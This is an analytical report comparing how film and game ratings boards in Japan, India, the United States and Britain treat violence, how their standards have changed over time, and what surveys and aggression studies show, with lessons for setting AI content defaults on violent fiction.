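Ubisoft's *Assassin's Creed Shadows* (2025) is set in feudal Japan, and much of the fighting is with swords. Outside Japan, players can choose in a menu whether enemies can lose their heads and limbs. Push Square's *Assassin's Creed Shadows PS5* (2025) reported that Ubisoft removed the dismemberment and the menu option from the Japanese version, and changed how severed body parts look. The game still received a Z rating, which already excluded minors, so the cuts changed what adults could see. In AI terms, a setting that users could adjust in other countries became a hard limit in Japan.

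Techland's zombie game *Dying Light: The Beast* (2025) also needed changes to get a Z. According to Video Games Chronicle's *Dying Light*, Techland removed visible internal organs, models of dismembered faces and torsos, and all nudity, and altered several female zombies. Amber V noted in *Dying Light's "most brutal entry yet" censored across PS5 and Steam* that Techland had used the game's realistic gore to advertise it elsewhere.

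Capcom released two Japanese versions of *Resident Evil Village* (2021), one rated D, for 17 and over, and one rated Z. According to Automaton's *Resident Evil Requiem pushes the limits of its age rating in Japan*, the D version toned down the gory scenes, while the Z version was closer to the international one but still had less blood and gore and no decapitations. So even adults in Japan who chose the Z version got a milder game than adults abroad.

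Capcom has since switched to a single Z version, starting with its remake of *Resident Evil 4*. Asked about a scene in which the hero crushes a zombie's head, Koshi Nakanishi, the director of *Resident Evil Requiem* (2026), told journalists that his team was pushing the limits of the Z category and that some moments might make players wonder how the game had stayed within it. CERO's limit may therefore be looser, or at least less predictable, than its reputation suggests.

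Some publishers have chosen not to release a game in a country rather than change it. Game8's *Assassin's Creed Shadows Gets Censored in Japan* reports that the makers of *The Callisto Protocol*, a science-fiction horror game, cancelled its Japanese release in 2022. They said the changes CERO required would keep the game from giving players the experience they expected. The 2023 remake of *Dead Space*, another space horror game, did not get a CERO rating either.

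In 2024 CERO passed *Stellar Blade*, an action game published by Sony, uncut with a D rating. According to Video Games Chronicle, Shaun Noguchi, the general manager of EA Japan, complained that CERO had rejected EA's *Dead Space* because players could see internal organs and the cut surfaces of bodies, and that *Stellar Blade* showed both. He posted screenshots from the *Stellar Blade* demo that showed bone in severed limbs and guts on the floor.

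Noguchi had a commercial interest, and a few screenshots can't establish that the two games are equally violent. CERO's code also allows the games to be treated differently, because it bases decisions on whether a depiction looks extremely cruel and how central it is to the game. In *Dead Space*, cutting off limbs is the main way to kill the monsters, so players see the results constantly. That might explain the decision, but neither the public nor other publishers trying to work out what CERO would accept had any way of knowing. The complaint is better evidence that CERO's limit is hard to predict than that CERO favoured Sony.

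PEGI rates games sold in Britain and the ESRB rates those sold in the United States, so the BBFC and the MPA did not rate any of the six games above. PEGI gave all six an 18, and the ESRB gave them an M, for 17 and over. CERO passed *Stellar Blade* at D, gave a Z to cut versions of three others, one of which also had a milder D version, and left two without a rating. An AI developer that used PEGI 18 as its standard for adults everywhere would therefore allow some material that CERO would not accept in any game.

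### Two Indian films

Two recent Indian decisions about one film show how little the amount of gore can matter to the result. The CBFC gave *Marco* (2024), an extremely bloody action film in Malayalam, an A certificate, so adults could see it in cinemas. In 2025 the board cited the violence when it refused to lower the certificate to UA, which the film needed before Indian television could show it.

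*Santosh* (2024), by the British-Indian director Sandhya Suri, is much less graphic. It follows a police constable who investigates the murder of a girl from an oppressed caste, and the BBFC passed it at 15. In March 2025 Suri said that the CBFC had asked for cuts too long and wide-ranging to make, and the film did not open in Indian cinemas as planned. The board objected to the film's depiction of police brutality, and also to its treatment of caste, misogyny and prejudice against Muslims.

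The gorier film reached Indian cinemas and *Santosh* did not. This fits the Indian guidelines, which cover public order and communal feeling as well as cruelty. *Santosh* is therefore weak evidence of how much violence India accepts. The board may have objected to a scene of a prisoner being beaten because the attackers were officers, and making it less bloody might not have helped. An AI developer who set an Indian default by adjusting only the amount of blood could miss that objection.

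### Cuts that spread beyond the rule

The cuts to *Dying Light: The Beast* also applied to the Japanese PC version on Steam, an online games store, even though PC games do not generally need a CERO rating. Neither Video Games Chronicle nor Amber V gives Techland's reason. It can't have been compatibility between versions, because Techland promised Japanese players seamless co-operative play with people using the overseas version.

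Cost is a more likely explanation. The game designer Suda51, who had to make a separate Japanese version of *Shadows of the Damned: Hella Remastered*, told reporters that developing two versions at once had greatly increased his team's workload and delayed the game. Techland already had to make a milder version for Japanese consoles, and selling it on PC too would have spared the company from maintaining a second version in the same country. It would also have avoided the awkwardness of selling Japanese PC players a bloodier game than console players got under the same title. Whatever the reason, a rule for console games determined what PC players could buy.

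A ratings board's review can also affect versions sold in other countries. Game8 reported that the overseas version of *Assassin's Creed Shadows* would have some changes to its Japanese-language audio, but did not say which lines were affected. Game8 did not establish that CERO's review caused the changes, but a publisher that records a single Japanese soundtrack has an obvious reason to use it in every market.

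Players can also get around a regional version. A PlayStation 5 will run discs from other countries, so a Japanese player can import the uncut game. Some players open an account registered abroad to buy from a foreign online store. Steam makes this harder, because what it sells depends on the customer's country and its terms forbid disguising one's location. Importing takes some effort and money, and someone who buys the local edition may never learn that a different version exists.

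Regional defaults in AI systems could spread in the same ways. A business that serves several countries might apply the strictest setting to all of them rather than maintain several, and users might connect through another country to avoid a setting they disliked. Cost would be a weaker excuse for using one setting everywhere than it is for a game studio, which needs new artwork and testing for each version. An AI developer could often change the default by changing a standing instruction, although it would still have to test whether the model followed it.

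## How the standards have changed over time

All four boards have changed their standards since they began, so a rating reflects the standard the board applied at the time. The BBFC rewrites its guidelines every four or five years after consulting the public. In the United States the definitions seldom change, but researchers have found that films in some categories became more violent anyway. Japan's CERO revised its age categories in 2006, and India's standards change when Parliament or the government amends a legal text. An AI developer who copies a board's standard therefore has to choose which year's version to copy. The developer's own default will also change, perhaps without anyone intending it.

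### The American categories

The MPA's scheme began in 1968 with four ratings: G, M (which later became PG), R and X. *"G" Is for Golden* (2018), the Motion Picture Association of America's fiftieth-anniversary history of the scheme, describes the addition of PG-13 in 1984 as the first significant change.

The immediate cause was *Indiana Jones and the Temple of Doom*, released that May with a PG even though it shows a man's beating heart being torn from his chest. Parents objected, and *Gremlins*, another PG film, added to the pressure. In June, The Christian Science Monitor's *Movie ratings system jolted by 'Indiana Jones'* described a stricter proposal than the one the MPA eventually adopted. It would have barred children of 12 or younger unless they came with an adult, as an R does for under-17s. The newspaper wondered whether cinemas would enforce such a rule, especially for a blockbuster,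 and noted that it might reduce ticket sales. The final PG-13 only cautions parents, so a child of any age can buy a ticket.

Most later changes concerned information and enforcement. In 1990 NC-17 replaced X, which the pornography industry had taken over, and the board began adding short explanations to its ratings. After the Columbine school shooting in 1999, the cinema owners' association announced with President Clinton that cinemas would ask young people for photo identification at R-rated films. In 2007 the board began considering smoking in its ratings. None of these changes moved the line between PG-13 and R for violence.

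According to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Gun violence in PG-13 movies continues to climb past R-rated films* (2017), fewer than a third of the 30 top-grossing films in 1985–87 were rated PG-13. By 2013–15 more than half were, while the share rated R had fallen from 40% to 23%. Studios had a commercial reason to aim for PG-13, which allowed stronger action than PG without turning any children away.

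### Thompson and Yokota on ratings creep

Critics call a gradual loosening of standards "ratings creep": a film gets a milder rating than it would have some years earlier. The best-known test of the idea is *Violence, Sex, and Profanity in Films* (2004), by Kimberly Thompson and Fumie Yokota, public health researchers at Harvard. They collected the ratings of films released between 1992 and 2003. To measure content independently of the ratings board, they used the parents' websites Kids-in-Mind and Screen It!, as Price and colleagues later did. Kids-in-Mind scores each film for violence and gore, for sex and nudity, and for profanity. Screen It! covers fifteen kinds of content, but its data began only in mid-1996. The two sites' scores agreed well.

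Thompson and Yokota found that content scores rose significantly over the period, and concluded that the MPA had become more lenient. The Harvard Gazette's *Study finds 'ratings creep'* (2004) reports that violence increased mainly in PG and PG-13 films, sexual content in PG, PG-13 and R films, and profanity in PG-13 and R films. The researchers also found that PG-13 and R films whose official explanation mentioned violence earned significantly more than those whose explanation did not, which gave studios a reason to include as much violence as a rating allowed.

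Jack Valenti, who had created the ratings and still ran the MPA, called the study "deeply flawed". *HSPH Finds Movies More Violent*, Esensten's article in Harvard's student newspaper, put the sample at 1,906 films and reported Valenti's argument that the researchers had ignored changes in society. In his view, a film that shocked people in 1969 was less offensive 35 years later. He was defending the drift more than denying it. The ratings board aims to reflect parents' standards rather than set them, so if parents become more tolerant, a board doing its job will pass more violence at PG-13. But a parent who relies on memories of PG-13 films from ten years earlier will still be misled, which was Thompson's practical complaint.

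The film critic SDG gave a more technical reply in *Ratings Creep?*, accepting that some creep was probably real but doubting that the study had shown it. Parents' websites may have become more thorough, in which case later films would score higher without containing anything worse. Screen It! had acknowledged recording religious profanity more carefully than when it started. SDG also criticized the pairs of films that Thompson offered as illustrations. In one pair, Thompson considered the 2002 sequel to *The Santa Clause*, rated G, more violent than the 1994 original, rated PG. The sequel has more slapstick, but in the original Santa falls off a roof and apparently dies, which might upset a small child more.

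Another problem with the study's conclusion is that it measured the average content of films in each category, which can rise while the threshold stays the same. If studios stop making gentle PG-13 dramas and make more action films that barely avoid an R, PG-13 films become more violent on average even though the raters have not relaxed their standards. The direct test would be to have the board rate the same film on two different dates.

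Re-rated films come closest to that test, and the examples SDG gives received stricter ratings. *Psycho* (1960) originally had the equivalent of a PG and later received an R. Franco Zeffirelli's *Romeo and Juliet* (1968), which ends in a double suicide and shows the young lovers naked in bed, went from G to PG, probably more because of the nudity than the violence. These examples show that American standards have not moved in only one direction, but a few films that distributors happened to resubmit can't establish a general trend.

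### Gun violence in PG-13 films

For *Gun Violence Trends in Movies* (2013), Bushman, Jamieson and colleagues had their own coders watch the films instead of relying on the websites. They randomly selected half of the 30 top-grossing films of each year from 1950 to 2012, 945 films in all. Coders first marked violent sequences, defined as physical acts meant to injure or kill, and excluded accidents, natural disasters and ordinary contact in sport. The rate of violent sequences more than doubled over the period.

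The researchers divided each of the 420 films released since 1985 into five-minute segments and counted those in which someone fired a hand-held gun and hit a living target. Ray guns counted, but cannons and hunting did not. Five coders rated the segments without being told a film's year or rating, and they agreed closely, with a reliability score of 0.91 out of 1. The objection about websites changing their habits does not apply, because the same team used one definition for old and new films.

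R-rated films averaged 2.15 segments with gun violence per hour, with no trend over time. Films rated G or PG averaged 1.26, with a slight decline. The rate rose only in PG-13 films, which had matched or exceeded the R-rated films since 2009 and were above the R average in 2012.

The size of the rise is much less certain than its direction. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *More gun violence seen in top-grossing PG-13 movies* (2013), the press release for the study, said gun violence had more than tripled since 1985. The centre's 2017 release said it had more than doubled by 2012. Bushman and colleagues put the starting rate at zero, while Pacific Standard's *Gun Violence Continues to Increase in PG-13 Movies* gives one incident per hour in 1985 and 2.63 in 2015. The sample had only 166 PG-13 films over 28 years, about six a year and probably fewer at the beginning, when the category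 was new. A couple of unusual films could greatly change the starting rate, so no exact multiple deserves much weight.

The 2017 update added films from 2013 to 2015 and found that PG-13 films still contained more gun violence than R-rated ones. In *G.I. Joe: Retaliation* (2013), nine of the 22 segments contained gun violence. The centre's *Rise in Gun Violence in Top U.S. Movies* (2025) reports that firearm violence in popular films rose by about 200% between 2000 and 2021. The Computational Social Science Lab at the University of Pennsylvania reports that characters talked increasingly about killing across 166,534 films released between 1970 and 2020. Neither result is broken down by rating, but they indicate that films in general have become more violent, which would raise average violence in some rating categories even if the standards stayed the same.

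The MPA declined to comment on the 2013 study. MPR News' *Study* (2013) pointed out that a sample of the biggest hits may reflect audiences' tastes as much as what Hollywood makes. It may reveal even less about the raters, since they also rate hundreds of less popular films each year.

The stronger objection is that the researchers counted violence without recording blood, suffering or realism. Their press release argued that PG-13 violence now reaches the level of an R, but the written PG-13 standard, worded the same in 2013 as in the 2020 rules, generally allows persistent violence if it is not realistic. A film full of bloodless gunfire can therefore score high on the researchers' measure and still comply with the standard. The head of the ratings board made roughly this defence to the Associated Press, saying that comic-book violence is less realistic and "neither graphic nor brutal".

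Bushman and colleagues give good evidence that gunfire in popular PG-13 films increased, and weaker evidence that the board relaxed its standard. The distinction may matter little to parents, because studios learned which kind of violence the rule allowed and supplied more of it. The 2017 update also questions the rule itself, citing a lack of known research showing that bloodless shootings affect children less than bloody ones. Ferguson and Markey, in *Violence in PG-13 rated movies not linked to violence in US society* (2019), accept that ratings creep may be occurring but dispute that it is linked to violent crime.

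### How parents' tolerance might shift

If the American board follows parents, and parents get used to whatever the board passes, the standard could loosen without anyone deciding to loosen it. *Parental Desensitization to Gun Violence in PG-13 Movies* (Romer, Jamieson and colleagues, 2018) tested part of this process. The researchers showed 610 American parents four 90-second clips of gun violence from popular films. One group saw violence that had been rated as justified in an earlier test, such as the father's in *Taken*, and the other saw less justified violence. Where necessary, the researchers removed blood and suffering from the clips to make them resemble PG-13 violence.

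Parents who saw justified violence were more willing than the other group to let their own child watch the film, and this difference grew as the clips went on. Both groups reported more distress with each clip, so Romer and colleagues concluded that parents were coming to see the violence as normal rather than no longer being upset by it. The change was small, with the gap between the two groups in the age they considered suitable widening by about 0.08 years, or one month, with each clip. An experiment lasting a few minutes can't show that the same thing happens over decades.

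Even so, the parents were still stricter than the rating. A fairly permissive parent would have allowed the justified violence from about age 15 and the unjustified violence from nearly 16. Only frequent cinemagoers considered an age close to 13 suitable, and they may have been more tolerant to begin with.

According to Graves, CARA regularly surveys parents and adjusts its ratings to match their current concerns. For the Motion Picture Association's *American Parents' Views on Movie Ratings* (2026), a research firm questioned 1,502 parents in November 2025, three years after a similar survey. Of the respondents, 85% thought the films they had seen in the past year had the right rating. Among the 220 who had seen a film they considered misrated, 72% said a rating was too soft and 12% said one was too harsh. A survey of this kind could detect a board's standards moving ahead of public opinion,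 but not the two changing together.

### Britain's scheduled reviews

For about thirty years before 2024, British standards mostly loosened. Kermode's *New BBFC guidelines published* describes the BBFC as having gradually relaxed its view of what children of different ages could watch. *Spider-Man* (2002) shows how this could happen. The BBFC first rated it 12, which barred younger children, though several local authorities overrode the rating. That August the BBFC replaced the 12 in cinemas with the 12A, which let children under 12 see the film with an adult. The category had become more permissive, but the film had not changed and the BBFC had not decided that it was any less violent.

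The guidelines that took effect on 1 May 2024, by contrast, were stricter on violence. The BBFC announced that violence might now need a higher rating in any age category, especially where a scene was intense or had a strong impact. It made the change after a consultation with 12,000 people, who were more concerned about violence than respondents had been in 2019. They also broadly supported how the BBFC already classified it, so the revision probably affects borderline cases more than ordinary ones. The announcement gives no example of a violent film that would have received a different rating, so the size of the change is hard to judge from outside.

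The same 2024 revision made some other standards stricter and others more lenient. The BBFC became stricter about sex scenes on the border between 12A and 15, and about some sexual and misogynistic insults. It became more lenient about brief, unglamorous cannabis use at 12A, solvent misuse, and some sexual references on the border between 15 and 18. A developer who responded by making every British setting more cautious would therefore have got several of them wrong.

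The BBFC expects these guidelines to last four to five years, so the next set should arrive in 2028 or 2029. Older decisions remain in circulation, including the 15 for *The Suicide Squad* in 2021 and the PG for *Wonka* in 2023, both made under the 2019 guidelines. They are still useful examples of what the BBFC allows, but anyone using them to instruct a model would need to check that the BBFC would make the same decisions today.

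### Japan's revision of 2006

CERO introduced its current age marks, A to Z, on 1 March 2006, less than four years after its rating system began. It warns buyers that some products on sale carry marks issued under the earlier criteria. Two games in the same shop could therefore have been rated under different standards, and a customer would need to recognise the older mark to tell.

CERO does not give a reason for the revision in its account of the system. The revision may have been intended to support the trade association's 2005 scheme to stop shops selling 18-rated games to minors. It came after the scheme, and a clearly marked adults-only category would have helped shops apply it, but this explanation is an inference from the order of events.

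CERO has kept amending its code since then, most recently in March 2025. It now also covers cloud gaming services and virtual-reality headsets, but that is little evidence of how much violence it accepts. The public evidence of any change in its threshold is ambiguous. CERO may have become more lenient between rejecting the *Dead Space* remake and passing *Stellar Blade* in 2024, or its reviewers may have thought the two games differed in an important way. Without the detailed criteria, publishers cannot tell a new standard from an inconsistent decision.

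### India's changes by law

India's 1983 certification rules stayed in force until March 2024. Under them, a single UA category covered every film between those for all ages and those for adults, with parental guidance advised for children under 12.

In 2016 India's information ministry appointed a committee under the film director Shyam Benegal to review film certification. The committee proposed that the Central Board of Film Certification (CBFC) should mainly classify films by age instead of ordering cuts, though it could still refuse a film that broke the law or exceeded the limits of the highest category. It also proposed splitting the UA (parental guidance) category into UA12+ and UA15+, and adding an "adult with caution" category for stronger films. Adults could then have seen a very violent film with a warning, where the board might otherwise have cut it.

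The government adopted only part of this, and the board kept its power to cut and refuse films. The Hindu's *Centre notifies Cinematograph (Certification) Rules, 2024* (2024) reported that the new rules introduced the current UA markers at 7, 13 and 16. The rules followed consultations with filmmakers, cinema owners and the public, and the first amendment of the Cinematograph Act in almost 40 years.

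In April 2021, before these reforms, the government abolished the Film Certification Appellate Tribunal, a specialised body that heard producers' appeals against the CBFC. Producers must now appeal to a High Court. The written standard on violence did not change, but the abolition may have affected how the board applies it. A producer with a release date approaching has more reason to accept a cut if the alternative is litigation. Fewer appeals would also mean fewer published decisions explaining how much violence the guidelines allow.

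The age tiers changed before the rules on violence did. The 2024 rules created three new tiers and a notification in May 2025 defined them, but the 1991 content guidelines stayed in force until September 2026. For two and a half years, the board had to sort violent films into the new tiers using guidelines that predated them.

The 2024 rules also made certificates permanent, whereas they had previously expired after ten years. Producers no longer have to renew them, but there is no longer a regular occasion to check whether an old certificate still fits. Indian audiences will increasingly see certificates issued under several sets of rules.

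### Dating, testing and revising an AI default

An AI default could change by any of these routes, and each calls for a different precaution.

Drift is the hardest kind of change to notice. A company may leave its written policy on violence alone while each new model, trained on different examples, writes slightly bloodier or milder scenes. The American dispute has lasted so long partly because nobody regularly gives the board the same film twice. A developer can run the equivalent test cheaply by keeping a fixed set of requests, such as a battle for a nine-year-old's story app and a stabbing in a crime novel, and running them on every new model before release.

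That comparison needs a safeguard against the problem SDG raised about the parents' websites. If the people or programs scoring the scenes become more tolerant, the scores will stay level while the violence increases. Rescoring some of the old scenes alongside the new ones would expose this. User satisfaction is a poor substitute for this test because, as Romer and colleagues' results suggest, people who are used to a certain level of violence may come to regard it as normal.

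AI companies could review their written violence policies on a schedule like the BBFC's. Announcing a review every few years gives the public a chance to object before there is a scandal, and publishing the changes by topic shows where the policy became stricter or looser. But four or five years is far too long to leave the model itself unchecked, since companies may replace a model several times in one year. They could test the model at every release and hold public reviews of the policy less often.

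Industry bodies revise their standards faster, and a developer should be able to correct an obvious mistake without waiting for the next review. PG-13 also shows a risk of adding a setting in the middle of a scale. The new category allowed violence that was too strong for PG, and studios began making more films to fit it. If a developer added a "teen" setting between its child and adult settings, businesses that now use the child setting might move up to it. The developer would need to monitor all three settings afterwards.

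Legislation matters most for regional defaults. A setting labelled "Indian standards" could refer to the rules of 1983 or 2024, and to the guidelines of 1991 or 2026. Naming the legal text and its date would be more useful, as would making someone responsible for checking when the text changes. The same applies to a setting based on the BBFC or CERO. Businesses often keep using an older model after a new one is released, so two versions of a "15" setting could be in use at once, much like CERO's old and new marks in the same shop.

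Unlike a ratings board, an AI developer can apply a new standard to every user overnight. This avoids a backlog of outdated ratings, but it can disrupt work in progress. A novelist halfway through a war story might find that the model now leaves out the kind of injuries it described the week before. Unless the law requires an immediate change, the developer could announce the new standard in advance and let existing projects keep the old setting for a time.

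## Surveys of public opinion and experiments on harm

Ratings boards defend their decisions by saying that the public accepts them and that they protect people, especially children, from harm. There is plenty of survey evidence on public acceptance in Britain and the United States, but very little in Japan and India. Researchers disagree about whether violent media make people slightly more aggressive or have no such effect, and a board could not work out from either answer where to draw the line between a 12 rating and a 15 rating.

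### What British viewers accept

We Are Family, a research agency that specialises in families, ran the 2023 consultation of 12,000 people behind the BBFC's current guidelines. The Market Research Society's *BBFC's 2024 guidelines research* says the surveys alone involved over 11,000, so probably fewer than a thousand people took part in the focus groups, film screenings and viewing parties for teenagers. The agency used 33 feature films and about 150 clips. It showed the clips of sexual violence in a separate online community, where participants could discuss them more safely.

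In *Changing with the times*, BBFC chief executive Austin (2024) explains that the board was particularly interested in material on the border between two categories. Participants regularly preferred the higher rating for borderline violence they found intense, dark in tone, notably bloody, sadistic or distressing. They judged actual scenes, so their answers are more useful than opinions about "violence" in general. But the BBFC chose the scenes, and people may be more cautious in a research session than at home.

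Respondents worried most about sexual violence, as they had in 2019, and next about suicide and self-harm, which had overtaken sex, other violence and drugs. The BBFC reports that 87% of parents and caregivers agreed with its ratings all or most of the time.

The BBFC's *Classification Guidelines Public Consultation 2019* (2019) explains in more detail how such agreement is measured. Researchers completed 10,091 interviews in 2018 and held 32 focus groups. They gave adult film viewers a list of 62 recent films, including some chosen because their ratings had been controversial or borderline. Of those who had seen the films and felt able to comment, 92% mainly or totally agreed with the ratings. That figure excludes the roughly one in five viewers who could not comment. Agreeing with an existing rating is also easier than arriving at the same one independently.

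The 15 category caused the most disagreement. Adults who objected to a 15 rating mostly wanted a higher one. Among teenagers aged 13 to 17, 32% disagreed with the rating of a 15-rated title they had seen, and most of them thought it was too strict. The BBFC suggests that many of these teenagers were under 15. An AI developer that consulted only parents about a teenage setting would therefore miss a large disagreement between parents and the teenagers who use it.

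The BBFC also surveyed visitors to its website, who were mostly young, male film enthusiasts. Only a small fraction of ordinary viewers objected to the 15 rating for *Red Sparrow*, a violent spy thriller, but 20% of website visitors did, all of whom wanted a higher rating. Complaints and feedback buttons could mislead AI companies in the same way, because the users who respond may have unusual views.

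Some focus group participants disliked the wording of the guidelines. One mother objected to "moderate" and "strong" because "We've all got different thresholds for it". The BBFC also commissions narrower studies. Its *Research* page lists reports on televised wrestling (2002), sexual and sadistic violence (2012) and domestic abuse (2020), and its guide to violence singles out all three subjects.

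### How American parents rate violence

The Motion Picture Association's survey of November 2025 asked parents for their views on existing ratings and had them rate invented films. The parents had children aged 5 to 16, and both parent and child had watched a film in the previous six months. Each parent read 16 short descriptions that combined a genre with different amounts of violence, nudity and swearing, then rated each film on a scale from 1 to 100. Scores of 10 to 36 meant PG, and 37 to 63 meant PG-13. By varying the descriptions, the researchers could estimate how much each element raised the rating.

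Parents would probably accept one non-graphic fist fight in a PG film, but a second would push the film to PG-13. Domestic violence belonged at PG-13 even if it was only mentioned. Nudity had a larger effect than violence. With everything else absent, a film without nudity scored 33, and one with a brief shot of bare breasts scored 52.

Genre had no effect on the predicted ratings at PG and PG-13. This is surprising, because both the British and the American guides treat comic or fantastical violence more leniently. But the same parents distinguished clearly between kinds of violence when the survey named them:

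| Type of violence | Parents very or extremely concerned about it in films their child would see | Parents who consider it inappropriate at PG-13 |
|---|---|---|
| Graphic | 49% | 65% |
| Gun | 49% | 63% |
| Horror | 44% | 56% |
| Realistic | 40% | 53% |
| War or battle | 31% | 40% |
| Action or fantasy | 27% | 35% |
| Cartoon | 20% | 32% |

The words "in this comedy" at the top of a description may not have been enough to make parents imagine a knife attack as funny. If so, boards are right to consider realism, but the survey's descriptions were too brief to test its effect properly.

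The answers on guns also depended on the question. In the table, 63% of parents considered gun violence inappropriate at PG-13. But in the exercise with invented films, the average parent rated a single scene of gun violence at about PG-13, even with some blood. The question behind the table did not specify how much shooting there was, so one parent might have pictured a massacre and another a single warning shot. If a developer asked users only whether they minded "gun violence", the answers would be hard to turn into a setting. Showing users several versions of the same scene would work better.

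Parents' overall confidence in the ratings has barely changed. The Motion Picture Association's *91% of American Parents Find Film Ratings Help Make Better Movie Choices* (2023) reported that 84% considered the ratings accurate, compared with 83% in the latest survey. The industry commissioned both surveys, and boards have an interest in favourable results. That interest also calls for caution about the BBFC's *Parents twice as concerned about children's online safety than their physical health*, in which almost nine in ten parents supported a partnership to moderate social media according to the board's own guidelines.

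### Australia's tests, and the gaps in Japan and India

Australia has a national scheme for classifying films and games and is considering new guidelines for it. The Department of Infrastructure's *Update to modernise and harmonise classification guidelines 2025* (2025) reports a September 2025 survey of 802 adults and 218 children aged 8 to 17. The respondents came from a panel recruited by random sampling, which makes them more representative than volunteers.

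The survey tested ideas for the system, such as new icons and age categories, rather than violent scenes. Most adults thought warnings about sexual violence, self-harm and suicidal themes were extremely important, and gave less weight to warnings about scariness, nudity or smoking. Most adults and children also found the words "mild" and "strong" helpful in warnings. The British mother's objection to those words may therefore apply more to their use as rules for examiners than as labels for viewers.

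Almost nine in ten respondents wanted an independent panel to classify content. About half supported industry involvement, and fewer wanted the government to do it. An AI company that sets its own violence defaults has no independent panel unless it creates one. The proposals are not yet policy. The government took public submissions on them until 4 May 2026, according to the Australian Department of Infrastructure's *Modernising and Harmonising Classification Standards*.

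The Japanese and Indian boards appear to have no comparable series of published surveys, so outsiders have little evidence of what Japanese or Indian adults would say about a particular scene. India's information ministry consulted the public before making its 2024 rules, but anyone could respond, so the consultation was not a representative survey. International studies of online content and AI include some Indian opinions and fewer Japanese ones, but none asked people to give violent fiction an age rating.

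### How people judge online content and AI output

Jiang, Scheuerman and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding international perceptions of the severity of harmful content online*, surveyed 1,696 Facebook users in eight countries, including India and the United States but not Britain or Japan. The survey covered 66 types of harmful content, from clickbait to the sexual exploitation of children. For each of 33 types, participants said how much they would fine the person who posted it and how much Facebook should spend to remove it immediately. The researchers combined the two answers into a severity score and ranked the 66 types for each country.

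The rankings were similar but far from identical. On a scale where 1 means the same order, the United States and India scored 0.75. The closest pair, India and the Philippines, scored 0.89, and the furthest apart, Egypt and Vietnam, scored 0.63. Countries agreed most about the worst and mildest content and disagreed most about content in the middle, where many decisions about violence fall. The highest and lowest severity rankings that countries gave pictures of mutilated people were 39 places apart.

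Violence as a group had a median rank of 23rd in the United States and 27th in Brazil, but between 40th and 46th in the other six countries. The Facebook users were judging posts, some of which would show real injuries, while film raters judge staged violence, so the American ranking need not conflict with the finding of Price and colleagues that American film ratings give violence relatively little weight. For the same reason, a developer should not set a default for fiction by copying people's views on social media moderation.

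Jiang and colleagues' country averages are also fairly rough, because about 100 people in each country rated each type of content and all of them were recruited from Facebook. The researchers concluded that platforms should adapt their rules by country. They acknowledged that people within a country may disagree too, but they compared averages, so their results don't measure how much people in the same country disagree.

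To look more closely at disagreement within one country, Google researchers and their colleagues had 104 Americans judge the same 350 chatbot conversations (Aroyo, Taylor et al., 2023, *DICES Dataset*). Other people had written the human side of these conversations to provoke unsafe replies. The raters checked for harmful content, bias, misinformation and several other problems, and the researchers counted a rating as "unsafe" if the rater saw any of them. About 60% of the ratings were "safe", 33% were "unsafe", and the rest were unsure.

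Aroyo and colleagues found that raters disagreed a lot, though they could not fully separate sincere differences of opinion from careless answers. The company's safety experts also differed from the majority of raters on 34% of the conversations, usually by judging a conversation unsafe when the majority did not. If the same is true of violent fiction, a default written by a company's safety staff could be stricter than most users want. Raters in both India and the United States judged a second set of 990 conversations, but the researchers' published analysis focuses on the American set.

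Similar differences appear with AI-generated pictures. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025) collected ratings from a demographically varied group. It found more disagreement among Latino raters about explicit content, and Black raters' judgements of bias were closer to those of raters applying a written policy. The researchers had no demographic information about the policy raters, so they could not tell whether expertise or background explained the differences between the policy raters and the varied group.

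*Collective alignment* (2025) compared public opinion with the Model Spec, OpenAI's rules for its models. About 1,000 people in 19 countries, including Britain, India, Japan and the United States, each ranked four possible replies to at least five requests. A separate AI model ranked the same replies according to the Model Spec. The two agreed about 80% of the time. Disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience or conspiracy theories.

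That 80% is an average over requests OpenAI chose, and it depends on how the ranking model interpreted the document. Participants had to read English, which probably made the Indian and Japanese groups less typical of their countries. OpenAI's account doesn't include results by country or whether participants wanted more or less graphic content. The study is better evidence that graphic content is a weak point in the company's rules than of what the rules should be.

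### Disagreement between countries and within them

None of these studies measured disagreement both within and between countries on the same violent scenes, so they can't show how much of it lies between countries. They suggest that people in the same country disagree a great deal, and that region explains little of this. The share of American parents concerned about violence, averaged over several types, ranged only from 44% to 47% across nine regions. The BBFC also found very little regional variation within the United Kingdom. Age and religion mattered more than region. Adults and teenagers objected to films rated 15 for opposite reasons, and people who practised a religion were more likely to think films were rated too low.

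Regional defaults may go against the views of only slightly fewer parents than a single global default. In the American survey, 46% of parents considered realistic violence appropriate at PG-13. Suppose that 60% did so in another country of the same size. Defaults that followed the majority in each country would exclude such violence in the United States and allow it in the other country, going against the views of about 43% of parents overall. The better of the two possible global defaults, allowing the violence in both countries, would go against the views of about 47%.

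If 95% of parents in the second country objected to the violence, however, a default that allowed it there would be hard to defend. Regional defaults are therefore most useful where countries differ sharply and people within each country mostly agree. The surveys contain few examples of this for ordinary fictional violence. The Australian proposals include an alternative based on personal preferences, which people could save on the classification website to see how well a title matched them. The site would not block anything.

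### Violent games and aggression

Boards that restrict violence to prevent harm need a different kind of evidence. Much of the recent research on aggression concerns video games, and the most informative studies follow the same young people over time. Researchers record how much the participants play violent games and how aggressive they are, then measure aggression again months or years later to see whether those who played more became more aggressive than their earlier behaviour would have predicted.

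*Metaanalysis of the relationship between violent video game play and physical aggression over time* (Prescott, Sargent and Hull, 2018) combined 24 such studies with more than 17,000 participants. The standardised effect was about 0.11 after accounting for earlier aggression, and about 0.08 after also accounting for the other factors the studies had recorded. An effect of 0.08 means that someone whose violent gaming was one standard deviation above average would later be 0.08 standard deviations more aggressive than otherwise expected. This difference is statistically significant but too small to notice in one child.

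Drummond, Sauer and Ferguson (2020) reached a sceptical conclusion from largely similar evidence. *Do longitudinal studies support long-term relationships between aggressive game play and youth aggressive behaviour?* combined 28 samples, totalling about 21,000 young people, and found a correlation of 0.06. In the studies that followed more of the recommended research practices, the correlation was about 0.01, which they could not distinguish from zero. The effects were also smaller over longer periods, which is hard to explain if the harm accumulates.

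The two teams report similar main estimates but disagree over whether the small remaining association is an effect of the games or a product of weak methods. A correlation of 0.06 accounts for less than half of one per cent of the variation in aggression, so even if the whole association is causal, violent games explain very little of why some teenagers are more aggressive than others. Those who take the effect seriously can reply that a small average effect matters when millions of people play, and that it may hide a larger effect on a few. That is possible, but a board would need to know who those few were before it could protect them with an age limit.

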